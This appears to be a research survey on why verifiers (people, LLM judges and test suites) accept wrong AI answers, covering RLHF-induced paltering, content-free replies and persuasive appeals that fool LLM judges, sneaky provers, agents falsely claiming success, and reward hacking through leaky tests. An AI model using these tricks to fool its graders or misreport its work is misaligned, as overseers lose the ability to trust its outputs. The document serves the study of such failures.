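Raising the solver's accuracy a by one percentage point raises the acceptance rate by one hundredth of the difference between the probabilities of accepting a right answer and a wrong one. (This difference equals the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate in the solver-auditor game.) A reward model with no access to the story can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so the difference is close to zero and extra accuracy raises acceptance by almost nothing. A solver given only a tenth of the story can hardly raise a anyway. When both lack so much of the story, training can only make the argument sound more plausible, which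 raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike.

When the verifier has better information, a solver can raise its acceptance rate by being more accurate, but it can still do so by being more persuasive. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Going from 49% to 72% accuracy then raises acceptance by 6.9 percentage points. If the solver instead stays at 49% and makes its wrong answers convincing enough that the verifier accepts 80% of them, acceptance rises by 10.2 points. At 72% accuracy, the same improvement in persuasion raises acceptance by only 5.6 points, because fewer answers are wrong. The incentive to persuade is therefore greatest on tasks that the solver usually gets wrong.

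### A salesman that knows better

A solver can convince people of a wrong answer even when it has the information to know better. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that has a table of product features, while the customer sees only the prices. The customer asks for a particular feature. The table shows that the cheapest product has the feature in a third of the 3,600 scenarios, shows that it lacks the feature in another third, and has no entry for it in the rest. They compared models before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction, and used a language model to classify what each assistant claimed.

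For Llama-3-8B, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows.

| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| the product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| the entry is missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| the product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, unlike in the reading experiment, the solver had the facts in its prompt. To check whether training had confused the model, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability of its answer as its belief. Training degraded the model's beliefs less than its claims. They measured the gap with a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between what the model believes and what it asserts. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. A truthful model scores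 near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. A model that asserts the same thing whatever it believes scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

After RLHF, misleading people with true statements, or *paltering*, did more harm than outright falsehood. An example is praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Liang and colleagues estimated how much paltering, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading talk reduced the value that shoppers got from their decisions. Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims did similar damage. Afterwards, the estimated damage from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, while that from unverified claims hardly changed. A verifier that checks statements one by one would pass a paltering answer, because each statement is true.

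The shop is an extreme case because it is designed so that honest answers disappoint the customer, and the assistant is rewarded before the customer finds out what the product can do. On the researchers' broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the four kinds of misleading talk became only 8% to 10% more frequent. Human annotators also barely agreed with one another on how to label these kinds of talk, although the language-model judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. The figures in the table are more reliable, because whether an assistant claimed that a phone supports 5G is a much clearer question.

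### Checking with and without the source

Several studies from 2026 measured how people check answers from AI models that were not specially trained to persuade them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that a model had supposedly extracted from popular-science articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer,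 while others also saw an argument for it, or arguments for and against it.

The rates for Irons and colleagues below follow from the averages they report for accuracy and acceptance.

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | the full article | 91% | 26% |
| Irons and colleagues | three matching paragraphs | 84% | 19% |
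| Irons and colleagues | a model's explanation | 98% | 60% |
| Palod and colleagues | nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Palod and colleagues | an argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the first study, people accepted wrong answers more than twice as often when they had an explanation instead of the source. They also accepted nearly every right answer, so overall accuracy was 81%, against 86% with the full article, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, which told people that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prompted that model to justify the answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes produced objections instead.

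Explanations look more helpful in the second study. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4, so people learned something from it. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group had 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

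A conversation gives a solver more chances to persuade than a single explanation does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people never learned the correct answers, the wrong assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and the right ones 38%. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%.

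Five conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time were not enough to teach people to distrust it. An assistant arguing for the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. The questions were chosen to be difficult, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right with two options to choose from. On easier questions, people would have more knowledge to help them resist wrong arguments.

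### Why a good argument is hard to see through

A solver's argument directs a checker's attention to particular evidence. A 5,000-token passage is nearly 4,000 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so an evaluator with three minutes can read about a fifth of it. The quickest check is to look up the sentences the solver quotes. If those sentences are in the passage, a wrong answer seems sound, though the sentences that refute it may well be in the part the evaluator didn't read. The wrong answer 721 in the earlier divisibility problem misleads a checker in the same way.

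A persuasive wrong answer passes the same checks as a right answer with a good argument. To tell the two apart, a checker has to look for evidence that the solver left out, which usually takes much longer than confirming the evidence it included. Training makes this harder by removing the warning signs that are easy to spot, such as contradictions, irrelevant quotations and programs that crash on the first test.

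More time should therefore help if people spend it on the source. Untimed readers, after all, established QuALITY's correct answers. But neither Wen and colleagues nor Irons and colleagues varied the time limit, and time spent on the argument may help little. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer over the most persuasive explanations, yet their accuracy did not meaningfully change across conditions. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely in cases where it was wrong.

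Showing people only the relevant parts of a source can also save time. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people given three matching paragraphs took 33 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 46 for people given the full article, and their accuracy was similar. A keyword search had picked the paragraphs, so no model was arguing for an answer. However, people who saw only the paragraphs rejected more right answers. The full article also seemed to work better for answers that summarised or listed several points, though that difference was not statistically significant.

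Evaluators can check a program more thoroughly by writing harder tests, just as they can check an answer about a story by reading the parts that weren't quoted. Suppose a wrong program has a 95% chance of passing each simple test and a 30% chance of passing each demanding one, and that the results are independent. It would pass five simple tests 77% of the time, but two demanding ones only 9% of the time. In the pilot study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators didn't try complex inputs such as large numbers or long strings.

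## Wrong answers that convince automated judges

An LLM judge can read a long answer in seconds, so it isn't constrained by the time limits people faced in the experiments above. But it has other weaknesses, and a solver that faces the same judge thousands of times in training has many chances to find them.

### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge receives the problem and the solver's answer, and may also receive a *reference answer*, which is a correct answer prepared in advance. The judge returns a verdict or a score, and many judges write out some reasoning first.

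A judge that has a reference answer only has to decide whether the solver's answer agrees with it, so a judge that accepts a wrong answer has failed at that comparison. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies such judges in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the judge's verdict determines the solver's reward. Developers use these judges because string matching can reject correct answers that are written differently from the reference.

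Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out whether the solver's answer is right. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, which goes wrong when the problem is too hard for them. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake. By the same logic, a judge that makes the same mistake as the solver will accept the wrong answer. A judge that only follows the solver's argument can miss the step where the argument fails.

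### Replies with no content

Zhao and colleagues found that automated judges can fail seriously even when they only have to compare an answer with a reference. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The solver's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

The researchers then tested ten such replies, some only a punctuation mark, on a range of judges and five question sets. Every judge had the reference answer to each question. The table gives the false-acceptance rates on one set, which covers many subjects.

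| Judge | Average over the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

If a judge accepts a reply 70% of the time, a solver that gets fewer than 70% of the problems right will score higher by giving that reply than by working honestly. If the judge accepts it only 3% of the time, the reply scores higher only on problems that the solver almost never solves. A solver therefore has much less to gain from trying to fool the most robust judges in the table, although o1 accepted one of the replies 10.8% of the time on another set of questions. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones.

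To fix this weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 graded answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. They then trained two judges on all 180,000 examples, after checking that none of the ten test replies was among them. On the set in the table, the smaller judge accepted none of the ten replies. It also didn't become too strict, as shown by its agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers, which was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

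A judge trained on only the original 160,000 examples accepted the empty replies just 0.1% of the time on the same set, so most of this robustness came from those examples. The extra examples made more difference on a set of general reasoning questions, where they cut the acceptance rate for one reply from 10.9% to 2.0%. The extra examples cover only replies that stop after the opening. Zhao and colleagues leave other patterns to future work, such as phrases near the end of an answer that suggest the solver has checked its work.

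Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped substantially, possibly because a judge that sees the question may solve it and compare its own result with the reference instead of the solver's. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help.

### Persuasive language in wrong solutions

Developers can filter out empty replies once they know about them, but a full solution that contains an error and a few persuasive words is harder to filter. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, which people checked. The researchers then added sentences irrelevant to the mathematics. These appealed to expert authority, majority opinion, the effort behind the solution or the judge's own past verdicts. Fourteen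 automated judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, without a reference answer.

All 14 judges were susceptible. The largest reported increase was about 8%, when an appeal to past verdicts raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. In the detailed results for four judges, this kind of appeal raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, by an average of 3.55% where it worked. That average leaves out the cases where the score fell, so it overstates the typical effect. Appeals to pity raised scores in only 7 of the 24 combinations. GPT-4o was the most robust judge, with increases of up to 4.2%. Larger judges were not much less susceptible, and changing the judge's instructions only partly reduced the effect.

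The increases from persuasion are small compared with the scores that wrong solutions received without it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave wrong solutions on one benchmark an average of 3.48 out of 5, and the most effective appeal raised this to 3.59. Some credit is reasonable for a solution with a single arithmetic slip, but if a developer accepts any solution that scores above 3, the high scores without persuasion would be a much bigger problem than the increase from flattery.

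### Is checking easier than solving?

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper at a 2026 ICLR workshop, found that models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, although many developers assume that checking is easier for them. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programs and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small local errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit grading criteria made them more accurate.

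*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar tendency in small models. For the three best judges, 60–65% of errors came from accepting a wrong answer. That share depends partly on how many test answers were wrong, so it is weaker evidence of bias than separate error rates for right and wrong answers would be. Some of the remaining errors were rejections of correct solutions that used unusual notation or methods.

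How often a judge accepts wrong answers also depends on which model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then had each model judge the answers of all 15. Errors by stronger solvers were harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once in 64 attempts.

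They attribute the pattern to the kinds of errors solvers make. Weak solvers contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop before reaching an answer. A strong solver may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks well structured. The researchers had another model search almost 99,000 wrong solutions for superficial errors, and it found fewer in those from stronger solvers. Two judges that reasoned at length before giving their verdicts showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

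Two other causes could exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17%. If an answer key contains mistakes, some of the answers marked wrong are correct, and this affects strong solvers most because they make few real errors. The second possible cause is that the judge and the strong solver both come from the Qwen series. Lu and colleagues found that models with better problem-solving skills were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. But the trend in Zhou and colleagues' data holds for nearly all the judges, so a shared model family can't explain most of it.

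Under the example payoffs of the solver-auditor game, a catch rate of 17% is too low to deter misbehaviour, even if the judge checks every answer and never raises a false alarm. Users may still see fewer wrong answers from a stronger solver, because it makes fewer mistakes. If a solver is right half the time and the judge accepts 32% of its errors, 16 of every 100 answers are wrong but accepted. If a solver is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 83% of its errors, about 8 of every 100 are. The judge contributes little in the second case because it catches fewer than 2 of the 10 errors.

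### Better judges and more judges

Zhou and colleagues found that judging accuracy rose with the judge's problem-solving skill on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off on hard ones. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both scored about 70% as judges, averaged over right and wrong answers.

Using a judge from a different model family is more promising. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that the gain from verification was largest when the solver and judge came from different families, and shrank as their answers became more similar. Having a model check its own answers added little. One reason may be that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 models.

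Adding judges works only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with models built specifically for judging. One of these specialised models made 84 high-confidence errors, and in 82 of them the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong one. High-confidence errors aren't representative of all errors, and some may reflect faulty human labels. On a medical benchmark, one version of the specialised model made 92 errors in total, and the LLM judges repeated 55.8% of its wrong verdicts, against a baseline of 27.5%.

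Splitting one verdict into several narrower ones can also help. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results in coding, robotics and medicine when the judge uses a finer scale, evaluates each answer repeatedly and considers each criterion separately. But criteria don't help if the judge can't apply them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could detect when agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, reported success after failing. On one benchmark, the best judge scored 64.0% on AUROC, where 50% is guessing. With the full task specification, the same judge scored 63.2%. The judges tended to treat a long and complex series of actions as a sign of success, whether or not those actions had changed anything.

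The judges did even worse at separating false reports of success from honest admissions of failure. Their AUROC was between 18% and 30%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because they rated the honest admissions as more likely to be failures than the false reports. If training used these verdicts as a reward, an agent that had failed would gain by claiming success.

*The Verification Horizon*, from June 2026, argues that coding agents now produce complex solutions easily and that checking those solutions has become the harder problem.

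### Training a verifier against a sneaky solver

A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its error rate against a solver that has learned to exploit it. The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore allows a model to act as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below a limit for every possible strategy the solver could use.

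*Prover-verifier games* are an attempt to train such a checker. Anil and colleagues proposed them in 2021 and tested them on simple tasks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied them to grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. They use one large solver, called the "prover", with two prompts that assign it a helpful or a sneaky role. Training rewards the prover for convincing a smaller verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role.

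Each round of the game has two phases. First, the researchers collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and train the verifier to score the right ones higher. Then they freeze the verifier and use reinforcement learning to train the prover against it on a separate set of problems. Both models start each round from their original weights, and only the collection of solutions grows more varied. The sneaky prover automates the repair by Zhao and colleagues, because it keeps producing wrong answers that fool the current verifier and can help train the next one.

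To calculate the prover's reward, the researchers compare each solution's verifier score with the average for several solutions to the same problem in the same role. Any solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns its distance from the average, positive if it suits the role and negative if it doesn't. For example, if four solutions score 3, 2, 0 and −1, the average is 1. The last two each earn −1, while the first two earn 2 and 1 if they suit the role, or −2 and −1 if they don't.

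| Solution | Verifier's score | Distance from average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 3 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| right | 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| right | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In this example, the helpful prover gets the largest penalty for the most convincing wrong solution. Training on the verifier's score alone would have given that solution the highest reward. The rewards differ because the method also uses an answer key to check whether each solution is correct. It therefore needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues hope that the behavior the prover learns will carry over to problems without them.

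The goal has two parts. *Completeness* means the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both hold at the equilibria of an idealised game, and only there. In this game, the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. Real models only approximate this game, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

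Over successive rounds of the experiments, new sneaky provers generally needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all attacks of up to 8,000 steps after the first round. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

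The benefits partly carried over to people. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only for correctness. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and later became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable, but it solved fewer problems, a loss of accuracy called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the tax at about 20 percentage points, with the helpful prover at 60%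 accuracy and the correctness-only prover at 80%.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find the answer and another explain it, and Kim and Lee do this. They first train a solver for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

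Again assuming that the verifier commits first, Kim and Lee prove that this game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts every faithful translation whose answer is right, and the verifier rejects every solution whose answer is wrong. They argue that a verifier that moves first can choose to make no mistakes. If some wrong solution could still convince it, the sneaky translator would use that solution and the verifier would lose. A translator that changed the solver's answer could always get a higher reward by keeping it. The theorem also covers cases where the solver is wrong, in which the verifier should reject the faithful translation. Like the earlier theorem, it describes a perfect verifier and doesn't show how to train one.

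In the experiment, the solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, the faithful translator 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. The tax on accuracy disappears almost by design, since the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge.

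It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee describe them as shorter and more structured, but ran no tests with people. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the method is useful only if the verifier or a person can reject those answers after the translator has tidied them up. A clear translation also might not reflect how the solver found its answer, so it could hide a shortcut.

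### Why one false step is so hard to find

Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover shows how wrong solutions can change with training against an improving verifier. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with a subtle flaw such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. When GPT-4 rated small portions of these solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating stayed very low. A judge that forms an overall impression will therefore tend to accept the later solutions.

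A single flaw also gives the judge only one chance to detect it. Suppose a judge detects each false step 40% of the time, independently of the others. It will catch a solution with four false steps 87% of the time, but one with a single false step only 40% of the time. Making the judge stricter raises the risk of false alarms. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it will flag at least one step in about a third of correct 20-step solutions.

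*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets for testing whether models can find such errors. The datasets contain correct and flawed solutions in which experts marked or described the errors. Recchia and colleagues explain how they made the datasets in an extended version of the paper. For one, they numbered the steps of 95 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and science, had a model insert an error into each, and checked the results by hand. For another, experts reviewed or rewrote wrong solutions to graduate-level science questions. These flaws had to be subtle enough to fool non-experts with internet access, but each solution needed a clear first error.

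Models had to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, name the error. A model that is good at recognising flawed solutions may be much worse at naming the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at naming the error. The best model found the first error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions. Even when o3 could compare each flawed solution with a correct one, it picked the same first error as the experts only 78.5% of the time. An LLM judge decided whether two descriptions meant the same error, so these figures also depend on that judge.

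Current research also tests judges on naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. For *Hard2Verify* (2026), people spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps of leading models' solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics problems. The paper tested 29 verifiers and found that, with a few exceptions, the open-source ones did worse than the closed ones.

In the hardest task in FindTheFlaws, models had to explain the error in arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a program worked, but for faulty reasons. The best model identified the error in 40.1% of these arguments, compared with 76.8% in the main set of flawed arguments about programs. A judge that works out its own answer and only compares conclusions would miss such errors. Human experts agreed with the reference description of the error in only 26.4% of these cases, so the task may be hard partly because people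 disagree about what counts as the error.

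## Wrong programs that pass the tests

A persuasive explanation doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests, but a wrong program can still pass if the tests leave out the inputs it gets wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a model's solution to a benchmark exercise that asks for a function returning only the positive numbers in a list. The solution wrongly converts decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The fix had to convert a database password to text, but the test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong fixes without the conversion passed.

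### Errors that repeat

A test suite normally gives the same program the same verdict every time, so a wrong program that passes once will pass whenever the solver writes it again. It receives a reward of 1 each time, as a correct program does, so more attempts will not separate the two. If a verifier instead reversed one verdict in ten at random, correct programs would receive an average reward of 0.9 over many attempts and wrong ones 0.1, so training would still favour the correct ones.

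Experiments with random noise are therefore weak evidence about gaps in tests. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added such noise to rewards on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Average performance stayed within 1 point of noise-free training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. Errors in real verifiers can be less independent. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight attempts at the same problem. They report a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group, where independent errors would give 0, though this may be because some problems are harder to check than others.

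### Training on a leaky suite

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how persistent errors affect training. Each of the experiment's two arms trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP exercises, in five runs of 400 steps with different random seeds. In the leaky arm, a program earned its reward by passing the exercise's original tests, about 3 on average. In the hardened arm, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests instead. Zhang then used the longer test suites to score both arms on 292 exercises not used in training, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

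Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and criteria before the relevant data existed. Later analyses are labeled "exploratory" and are weaker evidence.

In the main preregistered result, the leaky tests did little measurable harm. The hardened arm scored only 0.20 points higher on the new exercises, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss. But training had improved both arms by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark, so losing 0.75 points would still remove a sizeable part of the benefit. The leaky arm's training reward was 8.37 points higher than the hardened arm's, but the leaky arm did no better on new exercises.

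An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, where the short suites would fail. Zhang had each untrained model write 16 programs per exercise, and calculated what share of those that passed the short suite failed the long one. These programs are only *suspect*, because failing the long suite doesn't prove that they are wrong. The audit scores correlated strongly with the share of rewarded programs that were suspect during training (Spearman rank correlation 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order). On exercises that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were suspect, compared with 2.1% on the others.

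| Result | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and training | preregistered | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of suspect programs on flagged exercises | preregistered | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Suspect programs that were truly wrong | exploratory | 48% | 45% | 63% |

Zhang classified all 2,821 suspect programs from the Qwen runs under written rules and confirmed 47.57% as wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%. An earlier version of the rules had given 69%, but Zhang kept finding faults in the longer tests. For example, the expected outputs for an exercise on finding the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string came from a buggy reference solution, which returns 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. Other tests used inputs that the exercise doesn't allow, or timed out correct but slow programs.

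### Selection or learning

If training had taught the solver to exploit gaps in the tests, suspect programs should have made up a growing share of rewarded programs. The Qwen runs showed no clear trend: the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It was also flat for Llama and fell for DeepSeek. A preregistered follow-up trained the two replication models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly informative, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

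Zhang also looked for the same errors in the untrained models, on 11 exercises that kept producing suspect programs. On nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' suspect programs as among those from training. This exploratory result suggests that the short test suites selected errors the models already made, and that training did not teach new ones.

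GRPO's scoring helps explain this. Right and suspect programs in the same group get the same score if they pass, so the scoring doesn't favour the suspect ones. However, in about 12% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was suspect. Training could have amplified errors through those groups, but Zhang found no sign that it did.

These wrong programs look like honest attempts because the solver tried to do the exercise but made a mistake on a case the tests leave out. Zhang's scan found no signs of cheating, such as tampering with the tests. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the solver had not settled on one trick.

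A strong model can still find many of these mistakes by reading the code. In an exploratory test, GPT-5.6 ranked a right program above a wrong one about 96% of the time without running either, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 89% of the time. On programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, it did so only 62% of the time. The two sets of programs differ in other ways, but the drop is consistent with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that judges miss more errors from stronger solvers.

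The average may also hide damage on particular exercises. On the 47 held-out MBPP exercises with leaky tests, the hardened Qwen arm finished 1.6 points ahead, but five exercises accounted for 60% of the combined difference. For DeepSeek, the leaky arm finished 1.4 points ahead on such exercises. Zhang treats both results as exploratory and makes no claims about larger models or longer tasks.

### When persistent errors do damage

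Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that persistent verifier errors can ruin training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier with deliberate errors. In one set-up, the verifier accepted any reply containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

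With "Certainly", the solver mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly and added the word at the start. Its accuracy stopped improving because nearly every reply earned the reward, right or wrong. With "python", the solver learned to earn the reward by writing code, and it made up the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

The outcome depended mainly on how often the solver already used the rewarded pattern and whether replies with that pattern tended to be right. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another set-up, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one. When it accepted close answers only above or only below the correct value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, probably because the solver learned to aim too high or too low.

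Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between these results and Zhang's to whether the solver can find and reproduce whatever triggers the error. A magic word works on every sum, so a solver that learns it gains on all of them. The gaps in MBPP's tests vary from exercise to exercise. Ignoring empty lists may pass in one exercise and fail in the next, so the solver has no general habit to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in their tasks and models, and no experiment has isolated the cause. A more capable solver might find a trick that works against many test suites, such as storing the tested answers in a table.

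### Gaps in larger test suites

Tests for longer programming tasks have similar gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had a model write deliberately wrong fixes, called patches, for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The first version of the study reported that the tests accepted at least one wrong patch for 28.5% of these tasks, and for 25% of 16 usable tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection used for training. Zhang cites both figures.

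Rajan has since lowered the SWE-bench figure to 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks first counted as vulnerable, the only patches that passed were equivalent to the correct fix. The rate drops to 16.3% if only patches that a human reader called hacks count, and to 8.2% if a patch must fail on an input stated in the bug report. But a stronger attacker that saw part of the correct fix found patches on 28 of the 49 tasks that passed the tests and behaved differently from the correct fix. Some of those patches may be valid alternative fixes. The share of vulnerable tasks therefore depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong.

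An attack shows that a test suite can accept wrong patches, but such patches may be rare in practice. Rajan also examined patches from models that were trying to solve the tasks. Among 5,016 attempts in SWE-smith, a public training set, the audit confirmed 324 wrong patches that had earned a reward, or about 6%. On the leaderboard of DeepSWE 1.1, a 2026 benchmark, it confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones from five leading models, or 0.9%. Models judged the patches under strict criteria, so the true numbers are probably higher.

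### Sampling until something passes

Even a small gap in the tests matters a lot when the solver is usually wrong. Suppose the solver writes a right program with probability p, a wrong program passes with probability f, and every right program passes. Each attempt then gives an accepted right program with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted programs that are right is

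p / (p + (1 − p)f)

When 10% of wrong programs pass the tests (f = 0.1), the share of passing programs that are correct is 98% for a solver that is right 80% of the time, 71% for one that is right 20% of the time and 34% for one that is right 5% of the time. The test suite is the same in all three cases, but the weakest solver submits 95 wrong programs for every 5 right ones. In training, about two thirds of that solver's rewarded programs would be wrong.

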